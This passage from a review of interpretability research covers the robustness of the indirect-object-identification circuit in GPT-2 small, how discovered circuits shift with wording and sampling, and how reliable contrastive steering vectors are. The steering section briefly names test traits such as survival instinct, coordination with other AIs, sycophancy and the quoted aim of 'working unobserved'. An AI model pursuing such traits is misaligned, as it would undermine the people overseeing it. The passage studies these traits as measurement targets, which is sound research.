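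The 100% reuse of the heads is also weaker evidence than it appears. Wang and colleagues found that most of the name movers, including the negative and backup ones, also affected the next token on the random sequences. Heads this widely active will probably turn up in the circuit for any prompt that involves copying a name, whatever algorithm the model is following. The overlap may also be lower for other changes in wording. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests circuits found on one version of the IOI prompts against several others, including passive sentences and prompts with three people.

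The faithfulness scores also depend partly on the method. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that Wang's team defined their circuit by its connections but tested it by ablating whole heads, and shows that the score is very sensitive to such choices. A different form of ablation might therefore move the 2.586 closer to 1 or further from it. This doesn't make the original explanation correct, because S2 Hacking is itself an effect of the ablation, but the exact size of the mismatch reflects the test as much as the model.

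### Ordinary prompts that the circuit gets wrong

Repeating a second name changes the structure of the prompt, but the circuit and the full model can also differ without such a change. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) searched for inputs from the original task on which the two differ most. The differences on the worst inputs were much larger than average. Some of these inputs followed a pattern, with the circuit doing badly in romantic contexts, while others seemed random. A circuit for completing Python documentation had the same problem and tended to go wrong on inputs with a parameter named "file".

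The full model is also sensitive to details that the algorithm ignores. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) tested GPT-2 small on 300 IOI prompts with eight possible gifts. When the gift was "the keys", the model failed on 42 of 45 prompts. It failed on only 19 of the other 255 (7.5%). In prompt sets generated with other random seeds, the failure rate for "the keys" stayed between 75.0% and 93.3%.

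These failure rates are not comparable with the 99.3% that Wang's team reported, which is how often the model scored the recipient's name above the other name. Moghadasi and Ghaderi used a stricter test, whether the first word the model wrote was the recipient's name, and found an overall accuracy of 79.7%. A model that continued "John gave the keys to" with "the" would fail this test even if it scored Mary above John. The result therefore shows that the gift affects what the model writes next, but not that the circuit's heads picked the wrong person.

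Moghadasi and Ghaderi then looked for a cause among the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) at layer 8. One feature, automatically labeled "cryptographic keys", was about 56 times as active on failures as on successes, but further tests did not support the explanation that the model confuses door keys with encryption keys. If the feature caused the failures, accuracy should have risen when its contribution was removed, but accuracy on the keys prompts fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. The effect of the word "keys" was reproducible, but the feature was the strongest correlate of failure in only one of five runs with different prompts. A simple classifier on the raw activations also predicted failure as well as the 100 best features did, with an AUROC of 0.929 compared with 0.927.

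### The model's own mistakes

GPT-2 small wrongly prefers the giver on slightly less than 1% of prompts from the original templates. Zhang, Geng and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) that a circuit that explains the model should make the same mistakes. An average logit difference can't test this, because the prompts the model gets right outnumber those it gets wrong by more than a hundred to one.

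The researchers generated 100,000 prompts, of which the model got 884 wrong. They tested circuits on all 884 and on 10,000 of the prompts the model got right, counting how often each circuit chose the same name as the model. Since there are only two names to choose from, a circuit that fails to reproduce an error has given the right answer.

Three automated methods each searched for a small set of connections that keeps the output as close as possible to the full model's. Under mean ablation, as in the 2022 study, the three resulting circuits and the original circuit each matched between 97.3% and 99.5% of the model's correct choices, but only between 11.4% and 41.7% of its errors. The original circuit had a normalized faithfulness of 0.956, but it reproduced 15.2% of the errors and answered correctly on the other 84.8%.

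| Circuit | Size | Errors matched, mean ablation | Errors matched, resample ablation | Correct choices matched, resample ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (Wang and colleagues) | 26 heads | 15.2% | 40.6% | 91.2% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 11.8% | 24.8% | 91.5% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 41.7% | 51.4% | 97.8% |
| Edge Pruning | 256 to 268 connections | 11.4% | 17.6% | 93.7% |

Resample ablation replaces each missing output with the output from a single three-name prompt instead of an average over many. With this method, all four circuits score higher on errors but match fewer of the correct choices, and the original circuit's faithfulness falls to 0.644. Some of the extra errors may therefore come from the circuits getting worse at the task in general.

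Zhang and colleagues tested some of the possible innocent explanations for the gap. Models tend to make errors when the two names score almost equally, and any small disturbance can then change the choice. But when the team compared errors only with correct prompts that were just as close, the original circuit still matched 94.9% of the correct choices and 14.8% of the errors. The automated methods may also have too few errors to learn from. Giving errors half of the total weight in one method's search raised its score on them from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered its score on correct choices from 98.7% to 91.0%.

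The gap does not appear in every case. On the Python documentation task, one automated circuit matched 69.4% of errors and 65.6% of correct choices under mean ablation. Adjusting for close calls also narrowed the gap in several settings from the wider Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB).

### Adding the missing heads

To find what the original circuit leaves out, Zhang's team searched 3,574 possible additions, each an attention head at a particular position. They looked for a small set that would reproduce more errors without losing many correct answers, and chose 63. They then froze the larger circuit and tested it on 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which led to errors.

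The original circuit reproduced 14.2% of these errors and the extended one 75.1%. Agreement on correct choices fell by 0.41 percentage points, from 99.34% to 98.93%. The extended circuit reproduced 137 more errors but 106 fewer correct choices than the original, so total agreement improved only slightly. On a further 5,200 prompts, agreement on correct choices fell by 0.85 points, more than the team's limit of 0.5.

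Two controls tested whether the 63 additions reproduced more errors only because they made the circuit larger or more likely to answer with the giver's name. Random additions of matching structure reproduced between 17.3% and 41.3% of errors, with a median of 29.3%. Adding a constant bias towards the giver's name, set so that the original circuit lost the same number of correct choices, reproduced only 20.4%. The 63 additions therefore contain specific information about which prompts the model gets wrong.

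Some of that information concerns the gift. In one example, Sara and Courtney go to the hospital and Courtney gives a bone to someone. The answer should be Sara, but the model ranks Courtney higher. The added heads bring in information from the word "bone" that changes how the S-Inhibition heads read the repeated name, and the name movers then attend to the wrong person. Zhang and colleagues replaced the content the added heads took from the gift with the content for "snack", without changing the prompt, and 107 of the 137 recovered errors became correct answers again. They could not tell which property of the gift was responsible.

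A second route starts with five heads in the first layer. They change how the model represents the recipient's name, so the ordinary name movers retrieve it less strongly and the negative name movers retrieve it more strongly. This change alone reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. A change in the S-Inhibition heads' signal reproduced 120, so both changes reproduced some of the same errors.

The familiar heads still perform the task in both cases. The 2022 explanation omitted some of their inputs, as Nainani and colleagues also found when they traced the circuit on DoubleIO and TripleIO. However, the 26,000 prompts came from the same 15 templates that Wang's team used, so this was a held-out test, not an out-of-distribution one. It is an open question whether the extended circuit would match the full model's behavior when a prompt repeats both names.

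## How circuits change with wording, language and the sample of prompts

Most tests of the IOI circuit started from the heads that Wang's team found in 2022 and checked how well they matched GPT-2 small on other prompts. Researchers can also repeat the search on different prompts and compare the circuits it returns. These circuits vary with the wording, the language and the choice of examples, whereas they would be about the same if each task had one circuit. Some of the variation, however, comes from the search rather than the model.

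### Overlap and its ceiling

Researchers usually compare two circuits by intersection over union (IoU), also known as the Jaccard index. This is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one of them. The score drops quickly as circuits diverge. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 75 score only 0.6, because 125 connections appear in at least one of them. Researchers can calculate the same ratio for components, such as heads, and it is usually higher, since two circuits can use the same heads but connect them differently.

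Two circuits can overlap by only 60% even when the wording of the prompts is the same. Search methods score every connection and keep the highest-scoring ones, so changing a few examples is enough to move a connection across the cut-off. A split-half test measures this effect by dividing the original prompts into two random halves, finding a circuit for each and calculating their overlap. If the circuits for two wordings overlap by 60%, that is evidence that wording matters when the halves overlap by 90%, but not when they also overlap by 60%. The split-half score therefore serves as a ceiling, and the overlap between randomly chosen connections as a floor.

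### Circuits for rating prompts

Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) used this comparison in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a study of models that grade text from 1 to 5. For each task, they found the connections that most affected the rating by comparing pairs of prompts with opposite correct ratings. They then repeated the search with two altered versions of the prompt.

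The milder version changed only the instruction, from "On a scale of 1 to 5, how grammatically acceptable is this sentence?" to "Rate the grammatical acceptability of this sentence on a scale from 1 to 5." The stronger version also rephrased the question and renamed the labels that mark the parts of the prompt, for example from "Sentence:" to "Input:". The table shows how much the 100 highest-scoring connections overlapped.

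| Model | What the model rated | Two halves of the data | Reworded instruction | Renamed labels and new question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Grammaticality | 75.6% | 67.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Similarity of two sentences | 75.2% | 59.6% | 31.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Whether one sentence follows from another | 61.7% | 74.0% | 48.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Grammaticality | 34.9% | 56.2% | 34.1% |
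| Gemma-3-12B | Similarity of two sentences | 77.2% | 59.4% | 45.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Whether one sentence follows from another | 64.8% | 53.6% | 43.1% |

Feldhus and colleagues conclude that rewording the instruction changes a circuit about as much as resampling the data does. Their example is Qwen2.5-7B judging whether one sentence follows from another. The top 200 connections under the two wordings overlapped by 74.9%, which means they had about 171 in common, and the split-half ceiling was 65–70%. But this is the most favourable of the six settings. With 100 connections, the overlap exceeded the ceiling in two settings and was 8 to 18 points below it in the other four.

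A score can exceed the "ceiling" because each half contains only half of the examples and shares none with the other, while a reworded prompt can keep all the original examples. The split-half score is therefore a low estimate of how similar two circuits could be, so the shortfalls are more informative than the two successes.

The renamed labels had a clearer effect, reducing the overlap by a further 10 to 28 points. In five of the six settings, this put the overlap within the 24–49% range that Feldhus and colleagues give for circuits for different rating tasks. This version also rephrased the question, so the labels may not explain the whole drop. Between 51% and 66% of the components still overlapped, so the model was using many of the same components with different connections between them.

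### What changes when only the sample changes

Sampling affects other circuits too. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) treat a circuit as an estimate from a limited sample, like an average in an opinion poll. They searched for circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks: IOI, subject-verb agreement and greater-than.

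Michael Hanna and two colleagues introduced the greater-than task in a 2023 study of GPT-2. The prompt gives a starting year, and the model has to choose a later one. If a war began in 1732 and ended in a year beginning with 17, the last two digits should be 33 or more.

Méloux and colleagues mainly used EAP-IG, which uses gradients to estimate how much the output would change if a connection carried its value from a corrupted prompt. To imitate a change of sample, they built 100 new datasets by drawing examples at random from the original, allowing repeats, and searched for a circuit using each one. The average overlap between these circuits was 0.561, compared with 0.790 when they generated new datasets of the same kind and 0.799 when they paraphrased the prompts.

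Paraphrased prompts gave more similar circuits than resampled ones, which seems odd. The researchers conclude that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in wording than the choice of individual connections is to sampling noise. However, the two results aren't fully comparable. Sampling with replacement leaves out about 37% of the original examples on average and repeats others, so a resampled dataset has less variety than a fresh one. The paraphrase figure also excludes subject-verb agreement, because the researchers considered those prompts too simple to paraphrase.

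The resampled circuits also gave a different answer from the full model most often, on 44% of prompts, compared with 30% for the new datasets and 15% for the paraphrases.

One cause is that the same connection matters much more on some prompts than on others. The team calculated the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small on individual prompts, without gradient shortcuts, and found that the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With a faster approximation, it often exceeded the mean. Averaging over more prompts would reduce this noise, but with a strict cut-off, small differences in score can still produce different circuits.

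The circuit also depends on the search settings, even when the data stay the same. On the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one combination of settings gave a circuit of 28 connections and another gave a circuit of 10. They shared only three connections, an overlap of 0.086. Part of the low score comes from the difference in size, since the overlap could not have exceeded 10/28, or 0.36, even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one. But the two circuits disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 19% and 20% of prompts, so neither is obviously *the* greater-than circuit.

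Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling is above 0.8. Their own average of 0.561 is below that threshold, as are all six split-half scores in the table above, although those scores come from a different test.

### One circuit for each prompt

Averaging over many prompts can also hide differences between them. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each indirect object identification (IOI) prompt, using a method called ACC++ that needs one run of the model and no corrupted prompts.

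ACC++ traces a circuit backwards from the heads that directly affect the answer. For each head, it looks for the signals that made the head attend to a particular token. The head's score for a pair of tokens is *x*ᵀΩ*y*, where *x* is the activation vector at the current token, *y* is the activation vector at the attended token, and Ω is a matrix specific to that head. Singular value decomposition splits Ω into pairs of directions, and each candidate signal is the output of one earlier component along one of these directions. ACC++ removes the most influential signals from the calculation one by one until the head's attention to that token drops below a threshold. The removed signals become the circuit's connections, and the method repeats the procedure for the heads that produced them.

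Franco and colleagues used 15 sentence patterns, each with the names in both orders. When John is the giver, the recipient comes first in "When Mary and John went to the store" and second in "When John and Mary went to the store". They traced every prompt the model answered correctly, calculated the overlap between every pair of circuits, and grouped similar circuits.

GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two groups that matched the order of the names, with no clear subgroups for the 15 patterns. Pythia-160M's circuits formed many smaller groups that matched the wording. A grouping algorithm will find groups in almost any data, so the groups count as evidence only to the extent that they match prompt features the algorithm was not given.

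The difference in GPT-2 small is largely in the signals between heads. Many signals were the same for both orders, but one name mover, head 9 in layer 9, received very different input at the same token. When the recipient's name came second, four earlier heads marked it with a signal labelled "second item in a parallel pair", and the name mover used that mark to pick out the name. When the recipient's name came first, that signal could not identify it, and the name mover relied on more general cues about sentence structure.

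Franco and colleagues interpret these as distinct mechanisms, but they may partly be one mechanism in two states. Wang's team had already found that the S-Inhibition heads send a signal for where the repeated name first occurred, and swapping the names changes that position. Whether GPT-2 small has one IOI circuit or two therefore depends on whether a circuit consists only of heads or also includes the signals between them. The reuse of heads that Nainani and colleagues found on DoubleIO and TripleIO is compatible with either view.

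The labels are also less certain than the groups. A language model wrote them from text that produced strong signals, and a second check compared how well the labels fitted that text with how well they fitted random text. By this standard, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a meaningful label, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The researchers call the interpretations suggestive and don't trace what causes a feed-forward block to send a signal.

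They then translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced circuits in mGPT, a multilingual model. The same components appeared in all four languages, as earlier research had found. The circuits still grouped first by the order of the names, which suggests some signals are common to all four languages. Within each order, they grouped by language, so other signals were language-specific. The Spanish and Portuguese circuits mixed more than those of the other languages.

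In mGPT, circuits differed more between languages with less similar grammars (a correlation of 0.83) and between languages further apart on the family tree (0.88). In Gemma-2 2B, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.84. However, four languages give only six pairs, and each language appears in three of them, so a single unusual language could strongly affect the result.

### A circuit that held until someone added an adverb

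A new search may find a different circuit even if the old one still works. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) tested whether a circuit still worked by keeping it fixed and changing the sentences. Their circuit handles subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1b, where the model should continue "The key to the cabinet" with "is" and "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". It consists of 18 neurons and one attention head, which carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural to the position where the model predicts the verb.

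The team ran the model on a sentence about one key but gave the circuit the activations it would have had for several keys. If the circuit carried all the information, the model would choose verbs exactly as it does for "keys". The team measured the model's preference as the logarithm of the ratio between the singular verb's probability and the plural verb's. This was +3.48 for the original sentence and −3.48 for the plural one. Swapping the circuit's activations moved it to −2.30, which is 83% of the way. The team calls this percentage sufficiency.

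| Change to the sentence | Sufficiency |
|---|---|
| None | 83% |
| Adjective before the subject | 83% |
| Adjective before the second noun | 86% |
| Short phrase at the start | 81% |
| Phrase about a place at the start | 85% |
| Longer phrase between subject and verb | 88% |
| Adverb after the second noun | 42% |

Although the circuit was small and was found on a single sentence pattern, it also worked well on other constructions. Its sufficiency was 89% and 80% on sentences with two kinds of relative clause, 78% on sentences with nothing between subject and verb, and 82% on 80 sentences adapted from Wikipedia. Changing the subjects and verbs made little difference.

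The exception is a prompt with an adverb, such as "The key to the cabinet usually". The model still had no trouble choosing between "is" and "are", with a preference of +3.70, about the same as before. But the swap lowered that preference only to +0.56, so the model still slightly favoured the original verb. Yao and colleagues suggest that the eight neurons that turn the number into a verb may work only directly after a noun. They did not search for the neurons that do this after an adverb.

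This test avoids the problem behind S2 Hacking because the rest of the model runs normally while researchers change the circuit. But it doesn't show that the circuit could do the task alone. The researchers say that the circuit isn't the complete mechanism and that they chose some of its neurons by hand.

The same behaviour can also move to other components during training. Pythia-1b had learned agreement by step 2,000 of 143,000, mainly with two heads in layer 15. By step 18,000, the head in layer 13 that belongs to the final circuit had become the most important. The model's accuracy changed little over training, so a circuit can go out of date without a clear change in accuracy. In six of ten smaller Pythia models trained from different random starting points, the most important head also changed between step 2,000 and the end of training.

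### Building paraphrases into the search

One response to this variation is to look for what several wordings have in common, as *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does with a method called Spectral Circuit Analysis (SCA). SCA uses paraphrases, whereas most automated methods compare each prompt with a corrupted version, and the choice of corruption affects the circuit they find.

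For each task, the team took 100 examples and wrote or generated five paraphrases of each. The method calculates the gradient for every paraphrase, which shows how a small change to each of the model's weights would affect performance. It averages the gradients over the five paraphrases, so that effects specific to one wording partly cancel. It then uses singular value decomposition within each layer, separately for attention and feed-forward weights, and keeps the main directions that together account for 95% of the variation. To score a head, it multiplies how consistently the gradients in the head's layer point the same way across examples by how much the head contributes to the main directions.

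Zhang and colleagues tested SCA on 12 tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. They measured how quickly performance fell when they replaced the highest-ranked heads' activations with ones from corrupted prompts. SCA did about as well as EAP-IG and similar methods, or better, without needing corrupted prompts to find the heads, as those methods do. On IOI, SCA's top ten heads were all among the 26 in the 2022 circuit, as were EAP-IG's.

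The tasks included greater-than comparisons of years and of prices. SCA showed that their gradients had very similar structure, and identified two heads, in layers 9 and 10, as specific to comparing numbers. Restricting the model's activations to the directions associated with these heads raised the logit difference by 0.32 for years and 0.40 for prices, which is some evidence that the mechanism doesn't depend on the subject of the sentence. The paper describes the effect as confined to the two number tasks, but its table shows a statistically significant drop of 0.50 on IOI, so the heads are less specialized than it suggests.

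The method depends on paraphrases having similar gradients, which was truer of some tasks than others. The team divided the average distance between the gradients of two paraphrases by the distance between the gradients of different examples. The ratio was 0.13 for one version of subject-verb agreement, 0.34 for greater-than with years and 0.57 for IOI. It was 0.81 for a task about the colours of objects, so rewording an example changed the gradient almost as much as replacing it with another.

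Averaging also removes information that Franco's team found useful. If GPT-2 small uses different signals for the two name orders, averaging over both gives a single ranking of heads without showing that their inputs differ between the orders.

Zhang and colleagues' main results compare SCA with other methods by how well each method's ranking accounts for the model's performance. A direct test of stability would instead find circuits from two separate sets of paraphrases and compare their overlap with a split-half ceiling. The team says that the effects of some of their decisions, including the choice of paraphrases, need more study, and that the method needs to be tried on larger models.

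## Steering vectors that worked on some inputs and reversed on others

Researchers usually judge a steering vector by adding it on many prompts and checking whether the target behaviour becomes more common on average. The average can rise even when the vector makes the behaviour less likely on a large share of the prompts. Researchers found this problem in one of the most popular kinds of steering vector only when they tested prompts individually.

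### Contrastive activation addition

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) made steering vectors from sets of multiple-choice questions, with each set covering one behaviour. Some later papers credit the method, contrastive activation addition (CAA), to Rimsky and colleagues. One question about corrigibility, meaning a model's willingness to let people change it, proposes that the model use more slang and asks whether it consents, with yes as option A and no as option B.

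The team made two copies of each question. One ended with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, and the other with the opposite letter. They ran both copies through the model and recorded the residual stream at the letter, in one layer. The steering vector is the average difference between the two recordings:

*v* = (1/*N*) Σ [*a*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *a*(*x*, *y*⁻)]

Here *N* is the number of questions, *x* is a question, *y*⁺ is the letter that matches the behaviour, *y*⁻ is the other letter, and *a* is the activation vector at that letter. Both copies contain the same question, so subtracting them should cancel most of what the question contributes. To steer the model, the team added λ*v* at every position after the user's prompt, where λ sets the strength. A negative λ subtracts the vector and should make the behaviour less common.

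Panickssery and her colleagues tried this on two chat models from Meta, Llama 2 7B and 13B, with seven behaviours. For each behaviour they used 50 held-out questions in the same format. They also asked open-ended questions and had GPT-4 rate, on a scale up to 10, how much each answer showed the behaviour. The table gives their scores for λ = −1, 0 and 1. The multiple-choice scores are the average probability that the 13B model gave to the matching answer, and the open-ended scores are GPT-4's ratings of the 7B model's answers.

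| Behaviour | Multiple choice, −1 | 0 | 1 | Open-ended, −1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 2.30 | 2.82 | 4.70 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 2.60 | 3.28 | 3.84 |
| Preferring a smaller reward now | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 1.65 | 4.38 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 4.28 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
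| Sycophancy (agreeing to please) | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 4.60 | 4.62 | 4.62 |

Steering shifted most behaviours as intended in both the multiple-choice and free-text tests. On multiple-choice questions, however, adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the score instead of raising it. In free text, the refusal vector did almost nothing, and subtracting the coordination vector made coordination slightly more common, though it had been very rare to begin with.

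The open-ended test was out-of-distribution, and CAA did better than fine-tuning (further training that changes the model's weights) on sycophancy. A model fine-tuned to choose sycophantic answers on multiple-choice questions scored 0.00 for sycophancy in free text, below the original model's 0.58. The vector raised the score to 1.26. Larger multipliers made the text worse, so the team kept the multiplier small.

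### Averages that hide reversals

All of these scores are averages over 50 questions. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) also looked at individual questions, and they tested many more behaviours. They used 40 datasets, most of them from a collection generated by a language model to test other models for traits such as narcissism, interest in music and the desire for power. A typical question quotes a statement, such as "I can maximize my goals better by being secretive and working unobserved", and asks whether the model would say it.

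The team used 40% of each dataset to make the vector, 10% to choose settings such as the layer, and 50% as a held-out test. They tested Llama-2-7b-Chat, which Panickssery's team had also tested, and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, an Alibaba model that differs in size, architecture and training data.

For each question, they measured the logit difference between the matching answer and the other one at seven strengths, from λ = −1.5 to λ = 1.5. They then fitted a straight line to these values. Its slope is the steerability, or how much the logit difference rises per unit of λ. When the slope is negative, adding the vector makes the behaviour less likely instead of more likely, and the team called such inputs anti-steerable.

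The next table uses invented logit differences to show how a good average can hide reversals. It covers four questions about taking a smaller reward now, at three steering strengths.

| Question | Letter of the short-sighted answer | λ = −1 | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | −3.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 2 | B | −1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | A | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 4 | A | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
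| Average | | −0.75 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1 |

The vector pushes questions 3 and 4 the wrong way, but it appears to work because the averages lie on a straight line with a slope of 1. Counting the model's choices would also hide the problem. The model picks the short-sighted answer on questions 2 and 3 without steering, and on questions 1, 2 and 3 at λ = 1, so steering appears only to help.

In the real data, every behaviour had a wide range of slopes, including negative ones. Some datasets did fairly well, such as one about corrigibility, where most questions clustered around a high slope. In datasets with low typical slopes, the questions often split into two clusters, and in several datasets the vector moved almost half of the questions the wrong way. For those datasets, a positive average effect is almost no help in predicting how the vector will affect the next question.

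A negative slope does not always change the model's answer, as question 3 shows, so the share of anti-steerable inputs overstates how often steering produces a wrong choice. That share is still the right measure for testing whether the vector represents the behaviour, because a direction for short-sightedness should not make short-sighted answers less likely on half of the questions about it.

### Answer letters and the words "Yes" and "No"

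In the invented table, the slope averages 2.5 when the short-sighted answer is B and −0.5 when it is A. Tan and colleagues found a similar pattern in many of their datasets. In some, the letter and whether the matching answer was "Yes" or "No" together accounted for much of the variance in slopes.

How easily the model could be steered depended on which token was the matching answer. In one dataset about corrigibility, the model was easier to steer when the matching answer was B, and in one about self-awareness, when it was A. It was usually easier to steer when the matching answer was "Yes" than when it was "No". This is surprising because the team had balanced the data. The matching answer was A as often as B, and "Yes" as often as "No", so the average difference should not contain a direction for any one of these tokens.

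Language models often prefer one letter or position regardless of the question, and researchers can correct for this by adjusting the scores. The adjustment doesn't help here because it shifts the logit difference by the same amount at every steering strength, leaving the slope unchanged. The letters and the two words may also just be the easiest biases to find. In other datasets they explained little of the variation in slopes, most of which had no known cause.

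The team had steered every dataset at the same layer, so a poor result might have come from choosing the wrong layer for that behaviour. But when they repeated the search on the worst datasets, the best layer was nearly always the same. They suggested instead that the datasets might be too small or too poor in quality, that the models might not represent the behaviours as directions at all, or that the models might represent what people call one behaviour as several.

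### Changing the system prompt or the user's prompt

Tan's team also ran an out-of-distribution test that resembles practical use, in which a developer would make a steering vector once and then apply it under many different instructions. The standard system prompt (the developer's instructions, which precede the conversation) was an instruction to be helpful, honest and concise. The altered prompts contained instructions to have or lack the trait, such as "You believe you are being watched by humans". These either replaced the system prompt or came just before the user's question.

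In two of the four tests, the team made the vector under the standard prompt and applied it when the user's message encouraged or discouraged the trait. In the other two, they made it under a system prompt that encouraged or discouraged the trait and applied it when the user's message did the opposite.

Vectors that worked well under the original prompt tended to work well under the new one, with a rank correlation between the two steerability scores of 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. Rank correlation compares only the order of the datasets, so it would not change if every vector lost half of its effect. The scores were lower on average under the new prompts, particularly for Qwen, and some datasets were far above or below the trend.

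To see where transfer failed, the researchers divided the steerability of the transferred vector by that of a vector made under the new prompt. This ratio tended to be lower when the unsteered model behaved more differently under the two prompts, though the correlations were modest (−0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen). The vectors made under the two prompts also pointed in less similar directions when the model's behaviour differed more, and this relationship was stronger (−0.63 and −0.86). Tan and colleagues consider this a practical problem, since people mostly want to steer a model towards things it doesn't already do.

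These tests are fairly mild because they changed the instructions but kept the questions and the multiple-choice format. A harder test would measure the same trait in a different kind of text.

Steerability depended mostly on the dataset. The rank correlation between Llama's scores and Qwen's was 0.769 under the original prompt and 0.586 under the new ones. The team later added the much smaller Gemma-2-2b and the much larger Llama-3.1-70b, and the scores were highly correlated for every pair of models. A behaviour that is hard to steer in one model will probably be hard to steer in another, but the evidence doesn't show whether this is because the questions are badly written or because all these models represent the behaviour in a complicated way.

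### What the training activations reveal in advance

A CAA vector is the average activation for the matching answers minus the average for the non-matching ones, so adding it with λ = 1 moves the non-matching average exactly onto the matching average. Whether it moves an individual activation to the right place depends on how similar the difference between matching and non-matching activations is from one pair of answers to the next. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on 36 of the datasets with Llama-2-7B-Chat in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), develops the argument in more detail.

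Suppose activations had only two numbers, and two questions gave the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). The steering vector is their average, (3, 0), which points nearly the same way as each of them. If the differences were (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average would be (1, 0), and each difference would be mostly perpendicular to it. All four differences have the same length, about 3.16, but the steering vector has a length of 3 in the first case and 1 in the second, where larger parts of the differences cancel out.

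Dividing the average length of the differences by the length of the steering vector therefore measures how much the differences disagree. The ratio is 1 if they all agree perfectly, and about 1.05 and 3.16 in the two invented cases. In the real data, it was around 2 for the most steerable datasets and above 4 for the least steerable. Because the differences within a dataset had fairly similar lengths, these ratios correspond to average cosine similarities of roughly 0.5 and 0.25 between a question's difference and the vector, which is only loose alignment even for the best vectors.

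The other predictor is how well the activations for matching and non-matching answers separate along the steering vector. Braun measured this by dividing the gap between the two averages by the typical spread around them. The two groups formed separate clusters in steerable datasets and overlapped in the others. Both measures predicted a larger average effect and fewer anti-steerable inputs, and researchers can calculate both from the training data before steering.

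On the least steerable datasets, the groups overlapped along the steering vector, but Braun trained classifiers and found other directions that separated them almost completely. A linear probe could therefore have detected the distinction in the model's activations, even though the average difference between the groups captured it poorly.

Braun treats the letter bias that Tan's team found as one example of this disagreement. If the differences point one way for questions where A is the matching answer and another way for questions where B is, their average will fit neither group well. This account is plausible and also covers the unexplained variation, but it rests on correlations. Braun points out that a coherent direction for the behaviour inside the model could produce both agreement and steerability, and nobody can yet observe or control such a direction directly.

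Braun and colleagues also made vectors from seven kinds of training prompt, which varied in whether they included instructions, worked examples and the answer letter. Vectors for the same behaviour could point in quite different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. No kind of prompt was clearly better than the others. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all test questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

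Instructions and examples made the differences agree more, but did not make steering more reliable. One likely reason is that the same instruction appeared in every pair, so it added the same difference each time, whether or not that difference had much to do with the behaviour. Agreement is therefore useful for comparing datasets with the same prompt format, but raising it artificially doesn't seem to help. The test questions also all had the original format, which may have favoured vectors from prompts in that format.

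### Directions that detect a behaviour and suppress it

A vector that separates examples well can still push the model in the wrong direction. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) made average-difference vectors for the outputs of single attention heads in three newer models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. Some of these vectors had a high AUROC for detecting a concept, but adding them consistently made the concept rarer. One example was a vector for short-sightedness in Olmo.

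An inverted vector has the wrong effect on average across the whole set of questions, so reversing its sign fixes the problem. Anti-steerable questions, however, occur alongside questions that respond normally, so reversing the sign of Tan's vectors would help the anti-steerable questions and harm the rest.

Torop and colleagues found a way to spot inverted vectors without generating text. They steer one head and look at later heads that also detect the concept well. A normal vector moves the later heads' activations towards the side that indicates the concept, and an inverted one moves them away from it. They used this test to correct the signs of the vectors in inference-time intervention, an established method that steers the heads that best detect a concept. The correction improved results in 27 of 30 experiments, by between 0.9% and 138%.

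The wide range of improvements suggests that inverted heads matter a lot for some combinations of model and concept and hardly at all for others. The findings are compatible with Braun's, which concern the residual stream and how consistent the steering effect is. But selecting vectors by detection score alone could yield some that steer opposite to the intended direction.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) gives a reason why a detectable concept might be impossible to steer. Some directions barely affect the model's logits, so steering along them does little, however well they separate the concept. Across five models, including Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-7B, a measure of how well a concept lines up with the model's output correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect. These tests used controlled families of concepts, which are simpler than the personality traits in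 Tan's datasets.

### Open-ended text and newer models

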